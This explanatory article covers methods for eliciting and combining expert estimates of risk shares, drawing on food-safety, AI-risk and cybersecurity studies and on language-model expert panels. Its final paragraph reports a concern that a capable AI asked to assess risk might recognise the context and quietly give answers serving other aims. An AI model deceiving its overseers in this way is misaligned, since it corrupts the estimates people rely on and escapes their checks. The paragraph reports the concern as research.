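Another remedy is to ask yes-or-no questions, for which the even split is always 50%, and subtract one answer from another. Suppose an expert believes that A, B and C cause 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk, and *w* is 0.6. Asked for the probability that the cause is either A or B, the expert says 68% (48 + 20). Asked about B alone, the expert says 38% (18 + 20). Subtracting the second answer from the first leaves 30 for A, because the 20 points from the even split are in both answers and cancel out. The same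 procedure gives 18 for B and 12 for C, and rescaling the three numbers to total 100% recovers the expert's beliefs exactly.

The calculation works only if *w* is the same for every question. Researchers who developed a method from a similar model found preliminary evidence that the method reduces partition dependence. It requires more questions than an ordinary worksheet, which could be a problem because many experts already leave worksheets unfinished.

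An easier precaution is to give randomly chosen halves of the panel different lists. This would show how large the bias is, though it wouldn't remove it.

### Six options for an AI catastrophe

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed AI researchers in 2020, and three of the survey's six options described AI systems with the wrong goals taking control of the future. The median respondent gave these three a combined 50%, the same share they would get from an even split over all six options. They read this result as a sign that such worries were still common but far from the only ones.

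This is a reason for caution about the survey, but it doesn't prove that the list produced the result. Individual respondents didn't split the risk evenly. An even split would have given each option about 17%, but 51% of respondents gave at least two options 5% or less. Answers for each option differed from that option's average by a mean of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the option. The mean difference would be zero if everyone had split the risk evenly, and about 28 points if six equal groups had each put all the risk on a different option.

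Another reason for caution is that if every respondent had the same *w*, the pull would have moved all the answers closer to 50% without moving any past it. A respondent who believed 20% might have said 35%, and one who believed 80% might have said 65%. The median would have stayed on the same side of 50%, so a median answer of exactly 50% would mean that the median belief was also 50%. The list could still have produced the result if some respondents had barely adjusted from an even split, which is possible since most were very unsure of their answers. Describing takeover in three ways could also have made it seem more likely, as support theory predicts.

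A randomised test could help show how much the grouping of scenarios affects the answers. Half of the respondents would see the original six options, and the other half would see four: AI takeover, war, misuse and other. An even split gives takeover 50% on the first list but 25% on the second. If *w* were 0.7 and the median belief were 50%, the median answer would fall from 50% to 42.5%. A funder that set its budget by the median answer would move 7.5% of it because of the change in grouping.

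The "Other" category had the highest median in the survey, so the respondents were more alert to missing causes than the students who saw the pruned trees, but it is hard to know whether they gave the category a large enough share.

### Three ways to average three experts

The analyst has to choose how to average the experts' answers. The options include the mean, the median and the geometric mean. For the geometric mean with three experts, the analyst multiplies their answers for each risk and takes the cube root. The results across all risks rarely total 100%, so the analyst divides each by their sum to get the normalised geometric mean.

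These rules can give very different shares:

| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Second expert | 15% | 55% | 30% |
| Third expert | 15% | 55% | 30% |
| **Mean** | **42%** | **37%** | **21%** |
| **Median** | **15%** | **55%** | **30%** |
| **Normalised geometric mean** | **48%** | **31%** | **21%** |

If a funder divides 10 million in proportion to the shares, A gets 4.2 million with the mean, 1.5 million with the median and 4.8 million with the geometric mean.

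The median doesn't reflect how extreme the first expert's estimate is. If that expert had given A 20% instead of 96%, A's median would still be 15%. This protects the result if the first expert misread the question, but it loses information if that expert knows something the others don't.

The geometric mean favours A even more than the mean does. People often use it to limit the effect of large numbers, but with shares, very small numbers have the most effect. The first expert thinks A is 48 times as large as B, while the others think B is less than four times as large as A, so the first expert's ratio outweighs theirs. If the first expert had written 100%, 0% and 0%, the mean would have given A 43%, but the geometric mean would have given it 100%, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. One expert could therefore reduce the share of every risk but one to zero.

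The geometric mean can also change a risk's share when all the experts agree on it. Suppose two experts both give risk A 50%. One divides the rest into 45% for B and 5% for C, and the other does the reverse. The geometric means are 50, 15 and 15, which become 62.5%, 18.75% and 18.75% after rescaling. A gains 12.5 points only because the experts disagree about B and C. If the analyst merged B and C before averaging, A would stay at 50%. The arithmetic mean gives A 50% whether or not B and C are merged.

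The geometric mean handles new evidence more consistently than the mean does. Suppose all three experts in the table learn something that doubles the odds of A relative to the other risks. With the geometric mean, A's share becomes 65% whether the analyst updates each expert's answers before averaging or updates the average itself. With the mean, A's share becomes 50% if the analyst updates each expert's answers first and 59% if the analyst updates the average.

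The mean seems the best default for a budget. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean gives the expected share, which the formula for proportional funding requires. It also doesn't depend on whether the analyst merges categories before or after averaging. An analyst who suspects that an extreme answer is a mistake would do better to ask the expert about it than to switch to an averaging rule that hides it.

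### Medians that fall short of 100%

Medians usually don't add up to 100%, although they happen to in the three-expert example. In the survey of AI researchers, the medians (10% to 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other") add up to about 70% to 83%. A few very large answers raised the means, which were 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other", but had little effect on the medians.

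Treating the medians as a division of the risk therefore leaves 17% to 30% of it unassigned. Rescaling them to total 100% fills the gap but doesn't determine what the shares should be. From the same set of answers, the medians of the three takeover scenarios add up to between 30% and 37.5%, or about 40% to 48% after rescaling, while the median of the respondents' own totals for those scenarios was 50%.

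The choice between the mean and the median can matter most for a catch-all category. In the WHO's earlier food study, the mean and median were generally close for named foods. For "other food", the medians were about zero and the means were generally no more than 2%, because a few experts saw some chance that an unlisted food mattered. That difference is negligible for most food budgets, but in planning for catastrophes, a catch-all with a small chance of being very important might deserve more attention.

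### Shares without totals

Even the mean can mislead if the experts disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose one expert puts its probability at 50% and attributes 80% of that risk to A, while another puts it at 1% and attributes 10% to A.

| | Probability of catastrophe | A's share | Probability of catastrophe from A | Probability of catastrophe from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
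| First expert | 50% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Second expert | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| **Mean** | **25.5%** | **45%** | **20.05%** | **5.45%** |

The average of the two shares is 45%. But when the analyst averages the absolute probabilities first, A accounts for 20.05 of the 25.5 points, or 79%. Averaging in this way weights each expert's share by that expert's total:

**combined share of A = sum of (total × A's share) ÷ sum of totals**

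The weighting makes sense because a share describes what would have caused the catastrophe if it happened, and a catastrophe would be evidence about which expert was right. If both experts were equally credible beforehand, the first would have about a 98% chance of being right afterwards (50 ÷ 51), so the shares from the second expert, who thought a catastrophe very unlikely, should count for less.

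The drawback of averaging absolute probabilities is that the most worried experts can have almost all the influence. Suppose 19 experts share the second expert's views and only one holds the first expert's. A's average share is then 13.5%, but averaging absolute probabilities gives it 61%. The 61% figure is correct if all 20 experts are equally likely to be right. A funder who suspects that the one high estimate is a mistake should explicitly give it less weight, because averaging the shares instead would hide the problem.

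The averaging rule also affects A's share. For the two experts in the table, the geometric mean probability of a catastrophe is 2% from A (the square root of 40 × 0.1) and 3% from other causes (the square root of 10 × 0.9). A's share is then 40%, about half of what the mean of the absolute probabilities gives.

In the survey of AI researchers, estimates of the total ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so averaging absolute probabilities would give the highest estimate 1,000 times the weight of the lowest. It's impossible to calculate from the published summary how much this would change the combined shares, because the summary doesn't pair each respondent's total with his or her shares. Anonymous pairs would be enough for that calculation.

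Food safety mostly avoids this problem because all the experts use the same surveillance estimate of the total. The problem can still arise when experts first estimate the share of cases caused by food and then divide that share among foods. Suppose one expert attributes 80% of campylobacter cases to food and 80% of those to poultry, while another says 20% and 20%. The average of their poultry shares is 50%. But on average they attribute 50% of all cases to food and 34% to poultry as a food, so poultry's share of foodborne cases should be 68%.

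### Keeping uncertain shares at 100%

The shares must add up to 100%, so they can't all be at the top of their ranges at once. To account for uncertainty in a budget, analysts therefore need a joint distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole sets of shares, and not just a separate range for each share.

The simplest way to make the shares add up to 100% is to divide each set of random draws by its total, as the WHO's analysts did in their earlier study, but this rescaling can distort the experts' estimates. Suppose a panel is certain that poultry causes 80% of cases, and thinks eggs and produce are each equally likely to cause 0% or 20%. The means are 80%, 10% and 10%, which add up to 100%. If the analyst draws eggs and produce independently, the total can be 80%, 100% or 120%, and rescaling changes poultry's share to 100%, 80% or 67% respectively, even though the panel was certain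 it was 80%.

A second method uses the Dirichlet distribution, which produces only sets of shares that add up to 100%. The analyst gives each cause a positive number. A cause's mean share is its number divided by the sum of the numbers, and a larger sum means less uncertainty:

**standard deviation of a share = √[mean × (1 − mean) ÷ (sum of the numbers + 1)]**

With the numbers 5, 3 and 2, the mean shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the standard deviation of the first share is about 15 percentage points. Raising the numbers to 50, 30 and 20 leaves the means unchanged but reduces that standard deviation to 5 points. Because the sum of the three numbers controls the uncertainty about every share, this method can't represent a panel that is nearly certain about poultry but has little idea how to divide the rest between eggs and produce.

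Havelaar and colleagues used a more flexible method called probabilistic inversion. They asked their 16 experts for 90% ranges but not best estimates, and averaged the experts' distributions for each route with equal weights. A computer then drew many possible sets of shares (for example, 100,000), each adding up to 100%. It can draw a set by taking a random positive number for each route from a gamma distribution and dividing each number by their sum, which is also how one samples from a Dirichlet distribution. The computer then reweighted the sets until the ranges in the weighted sample matched the panel's as closely as possible.

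The following invented example uses four sets of shares to show how the weighting works. The panel thinks there is a 50% chance that poultry causes more than half of the cases and a 40% chance that eggs cause more than 30% of them.

| Poultry | Eggs | Produce | Starting weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
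| 20% | 60% | 20% | 25% | 20% |

The computer first raises the weight of the top row to 50% to match what the panel said about poultry. It then adjusts the second and fourth rows to match the 40% for eggs. This slightly changes the figure for poultry, so the computer corrects that again and repeats the adjustments until both conditions hold. The weighted mean shares are 51%, 32% and 17%, which add up to 100% because every row does.

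The Dutch results for campylobacter, from 12 experts, show how closely the method can match a panel's ranges:

| Route | Panel's 90% range | Range after inversion | Mean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 23–85% | 16–84% | 42% |
| Environment | 0–73% | 0–73% | 21% |
| Animals | 0–60% | 0–60% | 19% |
| Foreign travel | 0–28% | 0–29% | 12% |
| Other people | 0–12% | 0–12% | 6% |

Since the experts gave only ranges, the mean shares also depend on the analysts' assumptions about where in each range the true value is likely to be. The results hardly changed when Havelaar and colleagues repeated the calculation with the midpoint of each range as its median. Still, a funder who sees only "42% from food" might think an expert had given that figure.

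Probabilistic inversion sometimes has no exact solution. For example, a panel might give poultry and eggs each a 60% chance of causing more than half of the cases. Only one food can cause more than half, so those chances can't add up to more than 100%. For several diseases, the Dutch team had to accept a poor match to the panel's ranges. For enterovirus, which only two experts assessed, the team found no workable division among foods.

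## Testing experts and weighting them by accuracy

The mean, the median and the geometric mean all treat experts as equally reliable. If some experts are much better judges than others, a funder should rely on them more, but publications and reputation don't show who they are. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed his classical model at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s to identify the better judges by testing the experts.

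Experts give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every question. The target questions are about the risk shares, and the calibration questions are about quantities the study team can check, such as how many salmonella infections a national laboratory will report this year.

### Scoring an expert's ranges

The three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If an expert chooses them well, the truth should fall into the two outer bins 5% of the time each and into the two inner bins 45% of the time each. In this example, two experts have answered ten calibration questions:

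| Where the true answer fell | Expected | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 5% | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5th percentile and the median | 45% | 4 | 1 |
| Between the median and the 95th percentile | 45% | 4 | 1 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 5% | 1 | 4 |

About nine of the ten answers should lie inside an expert's 90% ranges. The first expert's ranges contain eight and the second's only two, so the second expert is badly overconfident. To turn the counts into a score, the analyst measures how far they are from the expected frequencies:

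**I(s, p) = sum over the four bins of s × ln(s ÷ p)**

Here *s* is the fraction of the answers that fell into a bin, and *p* is the expected fraction. An empty bin adds nothing. The sum is zero for a perfect match and grows as the counts move away from it. For *N* questions, the score is:

**calibration score = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2N × I(s, p)**

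The chi-square distribution describes roughly how large 2N × I gets by chance when an expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent. The score is therefore the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

For the first expert, each outer bin adds 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05), or 0.069, and each inner bin adds 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45), or −0.047. The total is 0.044, so 2N × I is 0.89 and the score is about 0.83. No expert can score higher on ten questions, because a perfect match would need half an answer in each outer bin. For the second expert, the same steps give a total of 1.363, a 2N × I of 27.3 and a score of about 0.000005.

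Faults other than overconfidence also lower the score. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, with five above the expert's medians and five below, scores 0.55, because ranges that never miss are probably too wide. If all ten answers lie inside the ranges but above the medians, the score is 0.001, because the expert keeps guessing too low.

Ten questions are too few to detect moderate faults. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only six of ten answers, with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, still scores 0.10. The same proportions on 20 questions would give a score of 0.006.

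### Turning scores into weights

An expert can do fairly well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the range from the panel's lowest 5th percentile to its highest 95th percentile and extends it a little, typically by 10% of its width. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's answer is compared with a flat distribution over that whole range:

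**information = sum over the four bins of p × ln(p ÷ fraction of the whole range that the bin covers)**

The analyst averages this over the questions. If the whole range runs from 0 to 100, percentiles of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, and percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The weight combines the two scores:

**weight = calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off**

The analyst then rescales the weights so they total 100%. The next table uses no cut-off. The well-calibrated expert gives wide ranges and the other two give narrow ones.

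| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 62% |
| Overconfident | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 38% |
| Very overconfident | 0.000005 | 1.15 | 0.000006 | 0.002% |

Suppose these experts' mean estimates of poultry's share of salmonella cases are 40%, 70% and 90%. The panel's mean is 67% with equal weights and 51% with these weights, so an agency that funded risks in proportion to their shares would move about a sixth of its salmonella budget away from poultry. The very overconfident expert has almost no influence, but the moderately overconfident one still gets more than a third of the weight because the scoring rewards narrow ranges.

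The cut-off removes experts whose poor calibration is unlikely to be bad luck. It also serves Cooke's aim that experts maximise their long-run expected weight by stating what they really believe. An analyst can fix the cut-off in advance or try several and keep the one that performs best. To compare them, the analyst scores each combined estimate on the same calibration questions, as if it came from another expert. The best cut-off can give all the weight to one expert, in which case the panel's published estimate is that person's opinion.

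### Whether the weights improve predictions

Robert Clemen, who had worked with Fox on how lists bias experts towards an even split, objected in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) that Cooke's supporters tested the model on the same questions they had used to choose the weights. A method that picks the experts who did best on a set of questions will look good on that set.

Luck alone can produce large differences in weight. When there are many questions, the scores of perfectly calibrated experts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among 20 such experts, the highest score would typically be about 0.95 and the lowest about 0.05. If those two experts gave equally narrow ranges, the higher scorer would get about 20 times the weight of the lower scorer, although they were equally skilled.

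Clemen tested accuracy-based weights by leaving out one question at a time, setting the experts' weights from the remaining questions, and using the weighted panel to predict the missing answer. He found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his model, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the panel is then scored on that same question.

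Colson and Cooke (2017) used larger test sets in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, which covers 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. When they tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. They then set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split of that size. Performance weights still did better in 26 studies, a result with about a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring if the two methods were equally good.

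However, Colson and Cooke judged the winner by the product of calibration and information. On new questions, the performance-weighted estimates were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. The method therefore won because its ranges were narrower, even though they were less reliable. With ten calibration questions, each test set also contains only two, which is too few to reveal much overconfidence. A funder who mainly fears false precision could take the same results as a reason to weight experts equally.

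Later work gives better evidence that experts differ in skill. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) used about 530 experts' answers to 580 calibration questions. The researchers randomly shuffled answers among members of the same panel to see how much performance would vary if no expert were consistently better than the others. The real differences were far larger than those produced by shuffling.

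The same study also compared the accuracy of best estimates. Combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights improved accuracy by 46% over averaging their medians, and using performance weights improved it by 65%. Equal weighting of the distributions, which doesn't require testing the experts, therefore achieved more than two-thirds of the improvement that performance weighting did.

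### The Dutch study of 2026

Hoffmann and colleagues found no comparable task on which to test their American panel, but later food studies did use calibration questions. The WHO's 2026 team based its questions on figures that were already available, which an expert might have remembered. Wijnen and colleagues asked for figures that nobody had published yet in their study of the Netherlands.

Their 43 experts came from Dutch universities, research institutes and public bodies, and assessed 26 pathogens between them. The 15 calibration questions were about five forthcoming annual reports on foodborne pathogens, infectious diseases and antimicrobial resistance. Experts answered them at a workshop or in online meetings without looking anything up. They then had two weeks to divide each pathogen's cases among seven routes, and the foodborne cases among 20 food groups. The team encouraged them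 to consult sources for this part.

For each pathogen, the analysts combined the answers in several ways, using both equal and performance weights, and kept the combination that scored best on the 15 questions. Wijnen and colleagues report that the performance-weighted combinations were both well calibrated and informative. Clemen criticised this kind of comparison, which uses the same questions to set the weights and to test them. The number of experts ranged from four each for *Vibrio* and *Yersinia* to 22 for campylobacter.

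Some of the results can be checked against other studies. Wijnen and colleagues note that their experts attributed 47.6% of foodborne campylobacter cases to poultry meat, which is close to the 48.2% from a Dutch genetic study, but the two figures measure different things. The experts attributed only 53% of all cases to food, so their estimates imply that poultry meat accounts for about 25% of all cases. The genetic figure is the share of all infections caused by bacteria from poultry, whatever the route. Both figures could be right, but their closeness is not evidence that the experts' estimate is accurate.

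The experts' estimates for listeria differ from the genetic evidence. A genetic study traced 62% of Dutch cases to cattle, while the experts attributed less than 5% of foodborne cases to unprocessed beef and no more than about 13% to any of the 20 food groups. Wijnen and colleagues say that differences in method and food categories may explain part of the gap, but that no single factor explains all of it.

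### From test questions to risk shares

In cross-validation, experts who do well on some calibration questions tend to do well on others. It is unclear whether they are also better at estimating risk shares, because the true shares are rarely available for comparison.

There is reason to expect some skill on the test questions to carry over to the target questions. Overconfidence seems to be partly a personal habit, so someone whose ranges for next year's infection figures are too narrow may well give ranges for poultry's share that are also too narrow. Centring a range correctly takes more specialised knowledge, and an expert can follow the national statistics closely without knowing how people catch norovirus. The Dutch study applied each expert's calibration results to every pathogen that expert assessed, which in one case was 18 pathogens. Its test also measured what experts knew from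 memory, although they could look things up for the target questions.

Calibration questions also don't detect errors that arise only when people divide a whole into parts. An expert can predict infection figures well and still give every food on a list of 20 a share of about 5%. Performance weights are therefore likely to improve the width of a range more than its centre. This makes them less useful for dividing a budget in proportion to mean shares, but they could help more in deciding how much to spend on research.

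No weighting scheme helps when a whole panel lacks the relevant knowledge. In 2008, the Dutch panel that Havelaar and colleagues assembled attributed 43% of hepatitis E cases to foreign travel and 25% to the environment. Later research found that many Dutch patients hadn't recently travelled outside Europe and identified dry raw pork sausages as the major source. Testing the experts in 2008 might have identified the most careful ones, but it couldn't have given them this evidence. A new panel later attributed 66% of cases to food and 11% to travel.

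Two tested panels can also give very different answers. For *Toxoplasma*, the Dutch experts attributed 66% of cases to food, while an American panel that had also answered calibration questions attributed 28% to food and 58% to contact with animals. Some of the gap may come from real differences between the countries or from how the studies defined the routes. A funder who saw only one of these studies could easily mistake its estimate for a settled result.

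### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Nobody can test experts on past AI catastrophes, so tests have to use smaller events that happen sooner. The largest set of results comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts.

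Both groups underestimated how well AI would perform. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
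| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the product of the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly AI improved, so they may provide little more evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by only a factor of two to four.

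The same problem would affect a calibration test made up of questions about AI. If AI improved much faster than an expert expected, all ten answers might lie above the expert's 95th percentiles, and the classical model would give the expert a calibration score of less than one in a trillion. The model treats the answers as independent, but if all ten depended only on the pace of AI progress, a perfectly calibrated expert would get this result 5% of the time. A fairer test would include questions whose answers have different causes, such as how many companies report AI-assisted attacks or whether a particular law passes.

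Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about green technology, and the experts missed by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

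Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

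The results give a funder little reason to weight people's long-range estimates by their short-range accuracy. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so giving the more accurate forecasters extra weight would hardly change the combined estimate. Short-range skill may not help people estimate risks in 2100, or 38 questions may be too few to measure anyone's skill well.

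The tournament's forecasts are more useful for estimating shares across different threats than shares within AI risk. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. AI's share is therefore roughly 50% for the experts and 38% for the superforecasters, although these are ratios of medians from partly different people. Whatever weight a funder gave each group when averaging these probabilities, AI's share would lie between 38% and 50%, so it matters little for this comparison which group is more accurate.

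That calculation doesn't help a funder divide money among AI scenarios, because it treats AI as a single cause. More results are due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters a 1% chance. The results will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction than less accurate forecasters do.

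### Nine experts on ransomware

Some researchers ask experts about the steps of a smaller, better-documented harm rather than about whole catastrophes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

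They asked human experts for estimates on one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small business. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Using the IDEA protocol, the experts estimated how each of the model's ten factors would change if attackers had AI that could solve a particular security task. Each factor came with five tasks of increasing difficulty, for a total of up to 50 estimates. Superforecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds.

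Murray and colleagues asked no calibration questions and weighted every expert equally. They combined the answers by having a computer repeatedly pick one expert at random and draw values for all the factors from that person's estimates. This keeps each expert's view of the attack intact, which avoids the problem Keith described of averaging rival models one number at a time.

Murray and colleagues had no known answers to test the experts against, so they checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when further from the group's average, as one might expect of people who know that their colleagues disagree. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation could indicate overconfidence, but an expert who was right when everyone else was wrong could also have one. The check measures how experts respond to disagreement, and Murray and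 colleagues acknowledge that all nine might be far from the truth.

The individual answers had more obvious problems. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, even though they ranged from easy to hard. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

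Estimates of single steps are easier to test than estimates of whole catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing them with controlled trials in which novices attempt a task with AI help. If experts say that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack, and a trial measures a smaller effect, the modellers can correct their estimate for that step. Such trials could also supply calibration questions if the experts predicted the results before they came out. The trials can't measure how many criminals will attempt the attack, and the experts in the ransomware study disagreed much more about such quantities than about probabilities of success.

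### Panels of language models

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to test language models as substitutes. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented personas, such as a malware analyst, and compared the answers with those of their human panel. The simulated experts' estimates of the probabilities of success were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

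Such gaps compound because the risk model multiplies its factors. If two factors are each 70% lower, the total risk is 91% lower (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). In some cases, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk were more than ten times the simulated ones.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the human ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 and found a possible reason for part of this gap. Their simulated experts put the average ransom payment too low. The instructions said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. The question asked only about victims who pay, but four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median for every task. Rewording a question for a human panel would have meant bringing the panel back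 together.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested the models on questions with known answers. They gave the models the success rates of various AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with one rate missing, and asked them to estimate it. The two models' estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates, and their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates lost most of their accuracy, so the models had been using knowledge about the agents as well as patterns in the numbers.

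The ranges were much less reliable than the best estimates. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz asked for plausible ranges and warn against reading them as calibrated intervals. A risk modeller who treated them as 90% ranges would underestimate the uncertainty. The classical model would give many of these simulated experts very little weight.

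Simulated experts also differed most from people on distant or unusual questions. Lorenz and Fritz used two language models to repeat a study that had used Cooke's model to combine 22 ice-sheet specialists' estimates of future sea-level rise. For 2050 with high warming, both language models expected melting ice to add about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. Performance weights don't explain the gap, because the human panel's median was similar with equal weights. For 2300, the two language models' estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

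Simulated panels contain less independent opinion than their size suggests. In the first round of the repeated ransomware study, answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After the personas had seen a summary of each other's answers, these gaps shrank to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts, and using several models adds more variety.

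AI systems are now excellent at ordinary forecasting. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found them statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test in July 2026. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which chance could easily explain, after leading by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

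Estimating a scenario's risk share is harder than ordinary forecasting because the estimate is conditional on a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems the Institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems have improved since, and the Institute is preparing a new test. Even a good result would cover only conditions that are sometimes met, such as a party winning an election. Researchers can't score forecasts that depend on a catastrophe in the same way.

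Jackson and colleagues raise a further problem that applies only to AI risk. The systems estimating the risk would be built in the same way as those that might cause it. A more capable system might recognise that it was being used to assess risk and give answers that served some other aim, and this would be hard to detect without known outcomes to check the answers against. Jackson and colleagues don't rule out simulated experts, partly because few human experts understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, but they want people with relevant expertise to oversee the estimates.
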